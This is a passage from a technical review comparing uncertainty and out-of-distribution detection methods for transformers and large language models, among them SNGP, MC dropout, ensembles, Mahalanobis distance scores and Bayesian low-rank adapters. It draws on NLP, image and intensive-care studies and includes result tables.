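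In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that SNGP detected OOD photographs better than MC dropout and deep ensembles. The abstract of their 2022 paper claims a consistent lead only over other single-model methods, and they count MC dropout as an ensemble method because it needs several passes. They present SNGP as a building block to combine with MC dropout or use in each member of an ensemble, and report that the benefits add up. This makes sense, because a better output layer might remove a mistake that every member makes, while averaging doesn't.

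### A test in three languages

The team that invented SNGP ran all of these comparisons. In an independent test, *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared three fine-tuned BERT models, using MC dropout, SNGP and DDU, with several LSTMs that had no pretraining. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time.

Each language had its own task and its own OOD text:

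- In English, the models sorted CLINC requests by intent, and the OOD inputs were 1,000 out-of-scope requests.
- In Danish, they marked names in news articles, and the OOD inputs were 109 tweets.
- In Finnish, they labelled each word's part of speech, and the OOD inputs were 2,122 passages from hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry.

MC dropout and the LSTM ensemble each used ten predictions per input. On the word-labelling tasks, the uncertainty of a sentence was the average over its words. The AUROCs, averaged over five seeds, were:

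| Model | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| BERT with DDU | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| BERT with SNGP | did not converge | 0.86 | 0.54 |

No method was best in every language. The three transformers were far better than the LSTMs at separating Danish tweets from news, while the LSTM ensemble did best in English and Finnish. All the methods struggled with the Finnish texts. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the English inputs were easier to detect because they were requests with new meanings, whereas the Danish and Finnish texts mainly came from new sources.

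These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ulmer and colleagues tried several uncertainty scores for each model and reported the one with the best AUROC. An engineer can't choose a score this way without already having OOD examples. The best score also varied by model and dataset. For DDU, it was the top softmax probability on all three datasets, rather than the density estimate that distinguishes DDU from an ordinary classifier.

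### Why SNGP failed to train

SNGP's results here reflect how hard it is to train more than how well it works once trained. In Danish, the SNGP model labelled only 22% of words correctly, while every other model labelled at least 90% correctly. The standard deviation between seeds was 35 percentage points, which is about what one successful run and four failures would produce. In Finnish, SNGP's accuracy was 18%.

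In the appendix to *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer and colleagues call the failure on CLINC puzzling, since Liu and colleagues had trained SNGP on the same dataset. They mention that they changed the implementation by averaging over random draws of the logits instead of using the 2022 formula, and by updating the covariance matrix throughout training instead of only in the last round.

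Neither change is a convincing explanation. The 2020 version of SNGP also used random draws. And in the algorithm that Liu and colleagues describe, the covariance matrix isn't used to fit the weights, so updating it earlier shouldn't stop the network from learning. The cause may be elsewhere in the implementation or in the training settings.

The English models show other signs of trouble. Liu and colleagues' ordinary BERT classified 96.5% of normal CLINC requests correctly. In Ulmer and colleagues' experiments, BERT with DDU and a single LSTM without pretraining each classified 79% correctly, and BERT with MC dropout only 45%. Their hyperparameter search chose learning rates of about 0.003 for DDU and 0.0003 for MC dropout, above the usual 0.00002 to 0.00005 for fine-tuning BERT. MC dropout's poor AUROC in English may therefore reflect a badly trained classifier. The Finnish MC dropout model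 had a learning rate within the usual range and labelled 87% of words correctly.

On Danish, SNGP labelled most words wrongly, yet it separated tweets from news as well as the two working transformers did. Many of the OOD sentences are very long, and the two sources also differ in vocabulary, so a network might detect such differences without having learned the task. A high AUROC shows that the score differs between two collections of text, but the score may not reflect what the model has learned about the task.

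### Spotting strange text and spotting mistakes in it

Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether the models were more uncertain about the words they got wrong. They used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same items. Here it takes every pair of words and subtracts the share that uncertainty and training loss put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. A τ of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On the Danish data, the results were:

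| Model | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| BERT with MC dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| BERT with DDU | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The transformers were better at recognising tweets as unfamiliar but worse at identifying the words in a tweet that they had mislabelled. For DDU, uncertainty and loss ranked about 78% of pairs in the same order in the news articles but only 63% in the tweets. The LSTMs' figures hardly changed, although in Finnish the contrast was weaker because the ordinary LSTM's τ also fell, from 0.29 to 0.19.

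A method can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, and which one matters depends on how the bank uses the score. If the bank sends every strange message to a person, it needs a score that separates strange messages from ordinary ones. To answer some text-speak messages automatically, it needs to know which of them the classifier is likely to misread.

More training data had a similarly mixed effect. Ulmer and colleagues trained the Danish models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 sentences. With more data, the pretrained models got better at the task and at separating tweets from news. But on the tweets, uncertainty often matched mistakes best in the models trained on the least data. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning gradually makes a pretrained model lose features that would have made it uncertain. That would be a form of feature collapse, but they didn't examine the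 hidden vectors to check.

In plots of how uncertainty varied within individual Finnish sentences, mutual information was generally low, which suggests that much of the total uncertainty was aleatoric. If this is typical, mutual information, the part of the score that should respond to unfamiliar text, is too small to affect the total much.

### Intensive-care patients

Evidence from medicine also counts against methods that rely on disagreement. In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data covered 21,139 patients and 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

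They did not test MC dropout. One of their models had two Bayesian layers before the output layer, whose weights are random variables with learned distributions. The other was an ensemble of 33 transformers with different sizes and one to three layers each. Both predicted deaths about as well as the best earlier model on the same data, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.868. (AUROC here measures how well the predicted risk separates patients who died from patients who survived.)

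Lindenmeyer and colleagues then discarded the half of the patients with the highest mutual information. The AUROC on the rest rose by 0.037 for the Bayesian model and 0.056 for the ensemble. These gains may partly reflect the predicted risk rather than useful disagreement between models, because mutual information depends on both. For example, if two models' logits differ by 1, logits of −0.5 and 0.5 give predicted risks of 38% and 62%, while logits of 3.5 and 4.5 give 97% and 99%. The same difference in logits therefore produces more mutual information when the risk is near 50%, and patients with a risk near 50% are hard to classify anyway.

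To remove this effect, they ranked each patient's mutual information only against patients with a similar predicted risk. The gains fell to 0.002 for the Bayesian model and 0.014 for the ensemble, so disagreement added almost no information beyond the predicted risk. Discarding patients by a score based on the spread of the logits made the AUROC worse before this correction and almost no different after it.

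Lindenmeyer and colleagues attribute the failure to how networks fill gaps in their data. Common training methods and ReLU units favour simple functions, so if the data form two separate clusters, each network tends to fit a nearly straight line between them. The lines start and end in the same places, so the networks agree in the gap even though no data support their predictions there. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network on clusters that alternated between high and low values. When they removed some clusters, the network replaced the missing peaks and troughs with straight lines. Beyond the edge of the data, small differences between networks can grow, but nothing in training ensures that they grow enough to be useful.

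This explanation is plausible but does not always hold. In Djupskås and colleagues' experiment, separately trained networks did disagree more inside a gap in the data. The clinical evidence is also less direct than the paper's conclusion about OOD inputs suggests. All the patients came from one hospital's records, and none in the test set were chosen to be unfamiliar. Because the training data included thousands of similar patients, there may have been little epistemic uncertainty for any method to detect. The clinical experiment shows that disagreement was a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, but the evidence about unfamiliar patients comes mainly from the small demonstration.

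A year later, the same group ran the missing comparison in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025), testing an ensemble of transformers against an SNGP transformer on the same prediction task. They created unfamiliar patients in two ways. One replaced measurements with random numbers, which makes individual entries look wrong and is closer to far OOD. The other swapped entries between patients, so each value is plausible but the combination may not be. The 2024 paper had suggested that recognising unusual combinations of realistic values may matter more in medicine than recognising obvious data errors, because it concerns how much the model knows when it makes a prediction.

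The ensemble and SNGP predicted deaths about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.85, but SNGP was better at recognising the artificial patients. The uncertainty score was the variance of the members' outputs for the ensemble and the variance from the Gaussian process for SNGP. This result supports using SNGP on a transformer, and it comes from outside the team that invented the method. But the comparison did not include MC dropout, the group that ran it had already recommended SNGP in its 2024 paper, and real unfamiliar patients may not resemble artificial ones.

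In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three approximate Bayesian methods for predicting deaths from prostate cancer. All three had an AUROC of 0.86 and were well calibrated on familiar patients, but their estimates of epistemic uncertainty differed markedly. A hospital could not tell from accuracy and calibration alone which method to trust on an unusual patient.

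### Results by type of shift

The table lists the leading method in each comparison. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the datasets and measures differ.

| Shift | Study and model | Best method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests (AUPR) | Liu and colleagues, BERT | SNGP, 0.880 | Ensemble 0.862, MC dropout 0.799 |
| Out-of-scope requests (AUROC) | Ulmer and colleagues, BERT and LSTMs | LSTM ensemble, 0.92 | DDU 0.88, MC dropout on BERT 0.80 |
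| Danish news to tweets (AUROC) | Ulmer and colleagues, BERT and LSTMs | MC dropout, DDU and SNGP on BERT, all 0.86 | LSTM ensemble 0.60 |
| Finnish text from new sources (AUROC) | Ulmer and colleagues, BERT and LSTMs | LSTM ensemble, 0.67 | MC dropout on BERT 0.64, DDU 0.61, SNGP 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to house numbers (AUPR) | Liu and colleagues, convolutional network | SNGP, 0.990 | MC dropout 0.971, ensemble 0.964 |
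| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 (AUPR) | Liu and colleagues, convolutional network | SNGP, 0.905 | Ensemble 0.888, MC dropout 0.832 |
| Distorted CIFAR-10 photographs (ECE) | Liu and colleagues, convolutional network | Ensemble, 0.087 | SNGP 0.090, MC dropout 0.116 |
| Artificial intensive-care patients | 2025 study by Lindenmeyer and colleagues, small transformers | SNGP | Ensemble |

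## Can a distance score on an ordinary transformer do as well?

SNGP changes a transformer's layers and makes its uncertainty depend on how far an input lies from the training data. If measuring distance explains most of SNGP's success, measuring it in an unmodified transformer should work about as well, with no special training.

### The Mahalanobis score

The usual way to do this is the Mahalanobis score. Take a transformer that engineers have fine-tuned in the normal way, run the training messages through it once and keep the hidden vectors. For each label c, compute the mean μ_c of its vectors. Then subtract from every vector the mean for its own label, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. This matrix describes how widely familiar vectors spread in each direction. The score of a new message with hidden vector h is

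score(h) = min over labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The score is the squared distance to the nearest label mean, measured relative to the spread. Suppose a label has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 1 along the first axis, 0.01 along the second and no correlation. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both one unit from the mean, but their scores are 1²/1 = 1 and 1²/0.01 = 100, because (1, 0) is one standard deviation out, which is ordinary, and (0, 1) is ten.

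The score keeps information that a softmax discards. Suppose one message has squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 from the three label means, and another has 101, 104 and 109. If the labels are Gaussian and equally common, each label's probability is proportional to exp(−distance/2), so both messages get probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Only the distances show that the second message is unusual.

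The method also takes little compute. *TrustMix* (2026) notes that Σ needs to be inverted only once per trained model. After that, each new message needs a single ordinary pass.

### A tie with SNGP

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tried the score on CLINC, the digital-assistant requests that Liu and colleagues used to test SNGP. The last column gives the share of out-of-scope requests that slip through when the threshold accepts 95% of normal requests:

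| Model and score | AUROC | Out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, softmax | 0.941 | 24.4% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 27.8% |
| BERT-base, SNGP | 0.969 | not reported |
| BERT-base, Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 0.971 | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 7.3% |

Podolskiy and colleagues' method effectively ties with SNGP. They say it outperforms SNGP, but its lead is only 0.004, and the SNGP figure, which they copied from Liu and colleagues' paper, varied by 0.010 between runs. A tie is still a good result for an unmodified BERT, whose softmax probability scored only 0.897 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

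RoBERTa's softmax probability did about as well as SNGP on BERT. Podolskiy and colleagues suspect this is because RoBERTa's pretraining data was larger and more varied. They also found that larger models did better on CLINC, so model size may have contributed.

They then looked at why the score works. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the means of the 150 intents are nearly at right angles to one another, and each request lies close to the mean of its intent. The familiar requests therefore vary along roughly 150 of the several hundred dimensions and hardly at all along the rest. Out-of-scope requests do vary along the rest, and the score divides that variation by the familiar requests' very small variance there, which gives out-of-scope requests large distances. Ordinary distance, which lacks this step, did far worse. Neither RoBERTa without fine-tuning nor the convolutional network showed the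 pattern.

This suggests why an ordinary transformer might not need SNGP's constraint on the hidden layers. SNGP's Gaussian process uses plain distances between hidden vectors, so if a layer shrinks one direction a thousandfold, differences in that direction almost vanish. The Mahalanobis score doesn't change, because the spread of the familiar vectors shrinks by the same factor.

Other results are less favourable. In Ulmer and colleagues' comparison, DDU's density estimate, which is closely related to this score, was never the best of DDU's measures. The 2024 review *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* concludes that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage over other scores for transformers, but not an absolute lead.

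### Finding a transformer's mistakes

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, compared these methods on a different task, detecting the model's own errors on familiar kinds of text. They fine-tuned ELECTRA to recognise paraphrases, judge grammar and the sentiment of film reviews, and mark names in news articles. For sentiment and names, they used only 10% of the training data.

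The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, averaged over six training runs. Lower is better. The values exceed 1 because the curve adds up errors instead of using error rates.

| Method | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| MC dropout, all layers, averaged probability | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| MC dropout, all layers, variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 6.3 |
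| MC dropout, last layer, diverse masks, variance | 22.3 | 16.7 | 49.8 | 6.1 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged probability | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |
| SNGP | 14.5 | 16.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis with spectral normalization | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |

The Mahalanobis score did better than SNGP on all four tasks, though only slightly on paraphrases. On the three sentence tasks, it also matched 20 passes of MC dropout while using only one. The Mahalanobis score and the softmax probability come from networks with the same training settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the score. Replacing the softmax probability with the Mahalanobis score improved error detection on the sentence tasks but worsened it on names.

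SNGP's result on names was very poor and varied widely between runs. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the result to SNGP being designed to classify whole inputs. SNGP also did poorly on Ulmer and colleagues' word-labelling tasks.

The diverse masks extend Shelmanov and colleagues' low-compute last-layer method. The software generates 100 masks and selects a varied subset. This added very little here. A version that chose masks using 5,000 film reviews as OOD examples did no better.

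Spectral normalization is the part of SNGP that is supposed to preserve distance, so adding it to the Mahalanobis score tests whether that part matters. It improved the average result on all four tasks, but never by more than the larger of the two versions' standard deviations between runs. Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each version, so some of the gain could come from those settings. On the grammar task, for instance, the normalized network trained for 15 rounds instead of 8, with a learning rate three times as high. With the softmax probability as the score instead, normalization made error detection worse on three of the four tasks.

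The normalization covered only one layer near the output, as in Liu and colleagues' BERT experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence for normalizing that layer, and it has no bearing on a transformer that preserves distance throughout.

The largest gain that Vazhentsev and colleagues report, a 46% reduction on paraphrases, should also be interpreted with care, because it comes from combining the Mahalanobis score with spectral normalization and an extra training penalty that pulls examples of the same label together. A different penalty, on confident mistakes, reduced the figure for softmax probability by about a third, from 22.3 to 14.6, without any distance score.

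The differences are modest in practice. If a person corrects the 20% of paraphrase cases with the highest uncertainty scores, accuracy rises from 88.4% to 96.0% with MC dropout, 95.2% with the best Mahalanobis version and about 94.7% with the softmax probability. The test set has about 400 sentence pairs, so MC dropout's lead over the softmax probability is about five pairs.

### Mistakes are not the same as unfamiliar inputs

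MC dropout was much worse than SNGP at recognising out-of-scope requests in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it was better at finding mistakes on all four of these tasks. The different models and data may partly explain this, but there is also a good reason to expect such reversals.

Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that OOD detection needs only epistemic uncertainty, whereas finding mistakes needs aleatoric uncertainty as well. A mistake detector should flag "My money isn't there", but an OOD detector should not. An OOD detector may need to flag "cc gone pls block", while a mistake detector should not if the classifier gets the message right.

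A distance score can find mistakes, probably because fine-tuning gathers each label's messages into a tight cluster and leaves ambiguous messages in between. Suppose two labels have means at 0 and 10 on a line, with a variance of 1. A typical message scores about 1, but one halfway between the means scores 25, even if it's in plain banking English. But a message that lands right next to the wrong label's mean gets a low score even though the answer is wrong.

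The result on names fits this account. An unusual surname may be far from anything in the training data but still easy to recognise as a name, in which case a distance score wrongly marks the prediction as uncertain.

### What pretraining already supplies

Liu and colleagues assumed that pretraining had already made BERT good at preserving distance. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, provide a partial test. They computed the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa straight after pretraining and again after ordinary fine-tuning. The AUROCs were:

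| Familiar text | OOD text | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a reasoning test | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | Film reviews from another collection | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 0.550 | 0.877 |

A pretrained model separated texts from different sources almost perfectly before fine-tuning, but less well afterwards. Uppaal and colleagues explain that fine-tuning splits one cluster of familiar texts into a cluster per label, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps between them. Detection of unfamiliar texts got worse the longer they fine-tuned, so they suggest stopping early.

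The last row shows the opposite. New topics from the same news source were barely distinguishable before fine-tuning. Part of that failure came from the score rather than the hidden space, because using the distance to the nearest training texts reached 0.816 on the same pretrained vectors. But fine-tuning improved that result too, to 0.925.

This also explains why Podolskiy and colleagues found fine-tuning so helpful. As in the news test, CLINC's out-of-scope requests resemble its normal ones in style but differ in content. A bank's classifier may need only pretraining to catch football commentary, but it probably needs fine-tuning to notice a new kind of banking request.

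The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the collections differ in length and format as well as subject, which makes them easy to tell apart. The two sets of film reviews also share the same labels, positive and negative, so a detector that rejects every review from the second set may be rejecting many that the classifier could label correctly.

More pretraining usually helps distance scores in vision transformers but doesn't guarantee good results. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested 12 models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, against five collections of OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance score did better than the softmax probability on every model, wrongly accepting 37.2% of OOD images on average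 compared with 52.7%.

However, its figure ranged from 25% to 46% depending on the model. For one family of vision transformers, an earlier stage of training on a larger labelled dataset cut it from 45.7% to 35.7%. In another family, EVA02, the version with such a stage did slightly worse than the one without it (40.8% against 37.6%). Accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict which models would do well.

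So pretraining often produces a hidden space in which distance is informative, without spectral normalization. These experiments don't show that this space preserves distance in SNGP's strict sense. Janiak and colleagues also didn't include SNGP, which might have done even better.

### Distances from several layers

Unfamiliar inputs can differ from the training data in vocabulary, grammar or meaning, and each kind of difference may show up in different layers. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) found in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* that no single layer of BERT or RoBERTa worked well for every kind of out-of-domain text. Their method computes one Mahalanobis distance per layer and learns weights for the 12 distances, using only unlabelled familiar text.

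Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined features from two layers of a ResNet-18. This is a convolutional network, so his results are only indirect evidence about transformers. He trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers, CIFAR-100 categories unlike those in CIFAR-10, and random noise. His method's average AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.873 for MC dropout and 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks.

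The Mahalanobis score didn't produce these results alone. Ray fed it into a small extra network along with two other measures, and trained that network on house numbers and noise. Two of the three test sets therefore contained kinds of images the network had trained on, although the individual images were new. On the third set, the combined score still beat MC dropout by a wide margin, 0.908 to 0.839. But MC dropout had masks only before the last layer, the placement that failed in Shelmanov and colleagues' experiments.

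A plain Mahalanobis score on the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 0.679, well below the 0.867 for the softmax probability from the same network. That network was also less accurate than Ray's own (87% against 93%), which may explain part of the gap between the two distance methods but not the gap with softmax.

Ray also reports that pulling each label's vectors closer together during training made detection worse, lowering the average from 0.948 to 0.937. He ran the version without this change only once, and the version with it varied by 0.009 between runs, so the comparison needs repeating.

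### When the score fails

The Mahalanobis score fails under feature collapse, as any output layer does. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a similar loss of information that can occur when a detector summarises a text by averaging all its token vectors. For example, a text with tokens at −1 and 1 has the same average as one with both tokens at 0, so the score can't separate them.

Near OOD inputs are hard to detect even without a complete collapse. CLINC has an intent for sending a text message, and Podolskiy and colleagues' detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". They regard such pairs, where the assistant supports only one of two related actions, as the greatest remaining challenge. Some of the apparent errors were labeling mistakes in the dataset, such as a request for today's weather forecast that annotators had marked as out of scope.

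Σ is hard to estimate from little data. BERT-base's hidden vectors have 768 entries, so the matrix contains 295,296 different numbers to estimate. If the bank has 500 training messages and three labels, the differences from the label means span at most 497 directions. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 271, so Σ has no inverse. Engineers can add a small constant to every variance, but the score then depends heavily on that constant.

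Having slightly more messages than dimensions isn't enough either. Suppose the vectors are Gaussian with a known mean, and the bank estimates Σ from 1,000 of them. The training messages then have an average score of exactly 768, but new messages of the same kind average about 3,300, because the estimate fits random variation in the training sample. A threshold based on the training scores would reject almost every customer message. With 10,000 training messages, the average for new messages falls to about 830. The bank should therefore set the threshold on held-out messages. If it has few messages per label, it can also measure distance from one overall mean, which Podolskiy and colleagues found less sensitive to the amount of training data.

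## How do the options change for large language models?

Distance scores are harder to use with a large language model that writes the bank's replies, because it has no short list of labels and few people outside its developer have the training data.

A large language model produces one token at a time. At each step, it applies a softmax to one logit for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a probability of only 0.12, though the model was fairly confident at every step. The probability is also split between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "The fee is £5" and "You'll pay £5".

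MC dropout has these problems too, and its outputs are also hard to compare. On the Bayesian interpretation, each dropout mask defines one network, so a whole answer should use the same mask. Ten passes therefore produce ten answers, and once two of them differ by a token, their logits are no longer comparable position by position. Generating ten answers with a model that has billions of parameters also takes a lot of computation.

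Monte Carlo dropout also requires extra computation in reward models, which score a language model's answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a design that puts a dropout layer just before the output layer, so only the last step needs repeating. In Shelmanov and colleagues' much smaller classifiers, this placement made error detection worse.

The options also depend on the user's access to the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists MC dropout as a white-box method, which needs the model's weights, and as one that requires full training. Most current language models were pretrained without dropout, and their users can't repeat the pretraining. Customers of a closed model, which a company offers only through an online interface, get text and sometimes token probabilities. They can't switch on dropout, read a hidden vector or add a layer.

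### Fine-tuning a small part of the model

With an open-weight model, the bank can confine both the fine-tuning and the uncertainty to a small set of new weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = W₀h + BAh

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A has eight rows and B has eight columns, so together they have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. However, the correction can depend on h only through the eight numbers in Ah.

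Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, count about 6 million adapter weights for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Giving each adapter weight its own variance adds only another 6 million numbers. Adapters also make ensembles more practical. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, point out that five large models often won't fit in memory, but many adapters can share one copy of the pretrained model.

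Yang and colleagues also argue that Bayesian methods have most to offer during fine-tuning. Large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, but they become overconfident when engineers fine-tune them on a few thousand examples. However, a Bayesian adapter treats the pretrained weights as certain, so if the model learned something false in pretraining, every version of the adapter starts from the same mistake.

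### Three kinds of random adapter

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts after ordinary fine-tuning has finished. It applies the Laplace approximation, which SNGP uses for its output layer, to the entries of A and B, giving them the covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Here F measures how strongly the model's predictions on the training data depend on each weight, and λ comes from the prior. F has 6 million rows and is too large to store, so the method approximates it separately for each layer as a product of smaller matrices. It then treats the logits as linear functions of the weights, so the logits have covariance JΣJᵀ. J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each weight for the given input. The final prediction averages over random draws of the logits, as in SNGP.

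Suppose there are two weights, λ is 1, and F is 99 for the first weight and 0 for the second. Their variances are 0.01 and 1. If an input's logit depends on only one of the weights, with a rate of 1, the logit has the same variance as that weight. The uncertainty is therefore high for inputs that rely on weights the fine-tuning data did not constrain. More data raises F, which reduces the uncertainty. This isn't quite distance awareness, because an unfamiliar input may happen to rely on well-constrained weights.

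BLoB, short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of A during fine-tuning but does not randomise B. B starts at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model's behaviour, and noise in B would make the early outputs fluctuate. Each training step draws one version of A and minimises the usual variational objective. At test time, BLoB averages the predictions from about ten draws.

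*C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small random matrix E between B and A, so the correction becomes BEAh. At rank 8, E has 64 entries. In each adapted layer, a small network takes the eight numbers in Ah and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of E, so the spread can vary from one input to another.

Rahmati and colleagues say that C-LoRA models only aleatoric uncertainty, which is consistent with its training objective. The objective has a KL term for every example, so the KL penalty and the likelihood term both grow with the data, as in Osband's objection to dropout, and more data need not reduce the spread. BLoB has a single KL term for the whole dataset, which matters less as data accumulate, so its spread can shrink. On an unfamiliar question, C-LoRA's spread is whatever the small network outputs, as in variational routing.

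### Results on familiar and shifted questions

Studies have compared all three methods with MC dropout on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for models fine-tuned on OBQA, the everyday science questions that Li and Wicker used, then tested on new OBQA questions and on college physics. The most recent results come from *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3.1-8B. The other two studies used Llama-2-7B. Accuracy and ECE are in percent. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so lower is better.

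| Study | Method | OBQA accuracy | OBQA ECE | OBQA NLL | Physics accuracy | Physics ECE | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | MC dropout | 81.7 | 13.1 | 0.77 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 1.67 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 82.1 | 8.7 | 0.52 | 31.6 | 13.9 | 1.36 |
| | BLoB | 81.5 | 3.8 | 0.50 | 31.6 | 18.3 | 1.46 |
| Rahmati and colleagues | MC dropout | 81.5 | 14.3 | 1.01 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 1.88 |
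| | BLoB | 81.4 | 3.8 | 0.51 | 33.7 | 17.6 | 1.46 |
| | C-LoRA | 78.3 | 4.0 | 0.59 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 1.42 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MC dropout | 87.2 | 9.8 | 0.62 | 46.5 | 33.1 | 2.02 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 87.9 | 8.9 | 0.94 | 46.2 | 13.2 | 1.28 |
| | BLoB | 87.7 | 3.4 | 0.38 | 47.0 | 12.3 | 1.28 |
| | C-LoRA | 86.9 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 40.4 | 30.3 | 1.88 |

MC dropout hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Across the six familiar datasets Zhang and colleagues used, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 12.1% for an ordinary adapter, 11.2% with MC dropout and 4.7% with BLoB. Accuracy was about the same for all three.

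The physics results are weaker than they look from the drop in ECE. A classifier that always gave each of the four options a probability of one quarter would have an NLL of 1.39 and an ECE of about zero. On Llama-2-7B, BLoB and C-LoRA both had a worse NLL than that, and MC dropout was worse still. A method can improve both measures by lowering its confidence on every question, so they don't show whether it detected that the physics questions were unfamiliar.

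Laplace-LoRA's results vary widely between studies. On the ARC-Easy science questions, Yang and colleagues reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.4% for Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues got 33.3% with the same model, and Rahmati and colleagues got 45.9% with an accuracy of 85%. At that accuracy, overconfidence can produce an ECE of at most 15%, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so the predictions must have been far too cautious. The method apparently depends heavily on how one fits the prior.

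C-LoRA also did worse when another group tested it. On Winogrande-small, a small set of common-sense questions, its ECE was 6.9% in Rahmati and colleagues' study and 16.8% in Zhang and colleagues'. The two studies used different models and may also have used different amounts of training. Rahmati and colleagues trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most datasets and its competitors for 5,000, and shorter training can itself limit overconfidence. Their ablation is more favourable to C-LoRA, since removing the small network that reads the input raised ECE on OBQA from 4.0% to 8.4%.

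Temperature scaling is again a strong alternative. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to fit the temperature, the average ECE over six familiar datasets was 18.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, 17.3% for MC dropout, 6.4% for temperature scaling and 4.8% for Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA can also fit its prior without setting any data aside, which helps when labels are scarce.

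### Why dropout does so little in an adapter

In these comparisons, MC dropout usually means applying dropout inside the adapter, at a rate of 0.1 during both fine-tuning and testing. This avoids the problem that the model was pretrained without dropout, but it leaves the pretrained part of the computation, W₀h, the same on every pass.

The masks remove entries of h before A multiplies it. If all 4,096 entries contribute equally to one of the eight numbers in Ah, the variance formula for dropout gives that number a standard deviation of only about 0.5% of its value. The spread is larger if big contributions cancel, but dropout training discourages that. Passes that barely differ can't do much to correct overconfidence.

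Zhang and colleagues' method, DALorRA, drops whole rank components instead, each consisting of a column of B and the matching row of A. With eight equal components and the same dropout rate, the standard deviation would be about 12% of the correction, more than 20 times as large. DALorRA also learns a separate probability of keeping each component, which adds only 520 parameters to Llama-3.1-8B. It places its prior on the masks rather than the weights, so its KL term is finite, whereas the one in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation is infinite.

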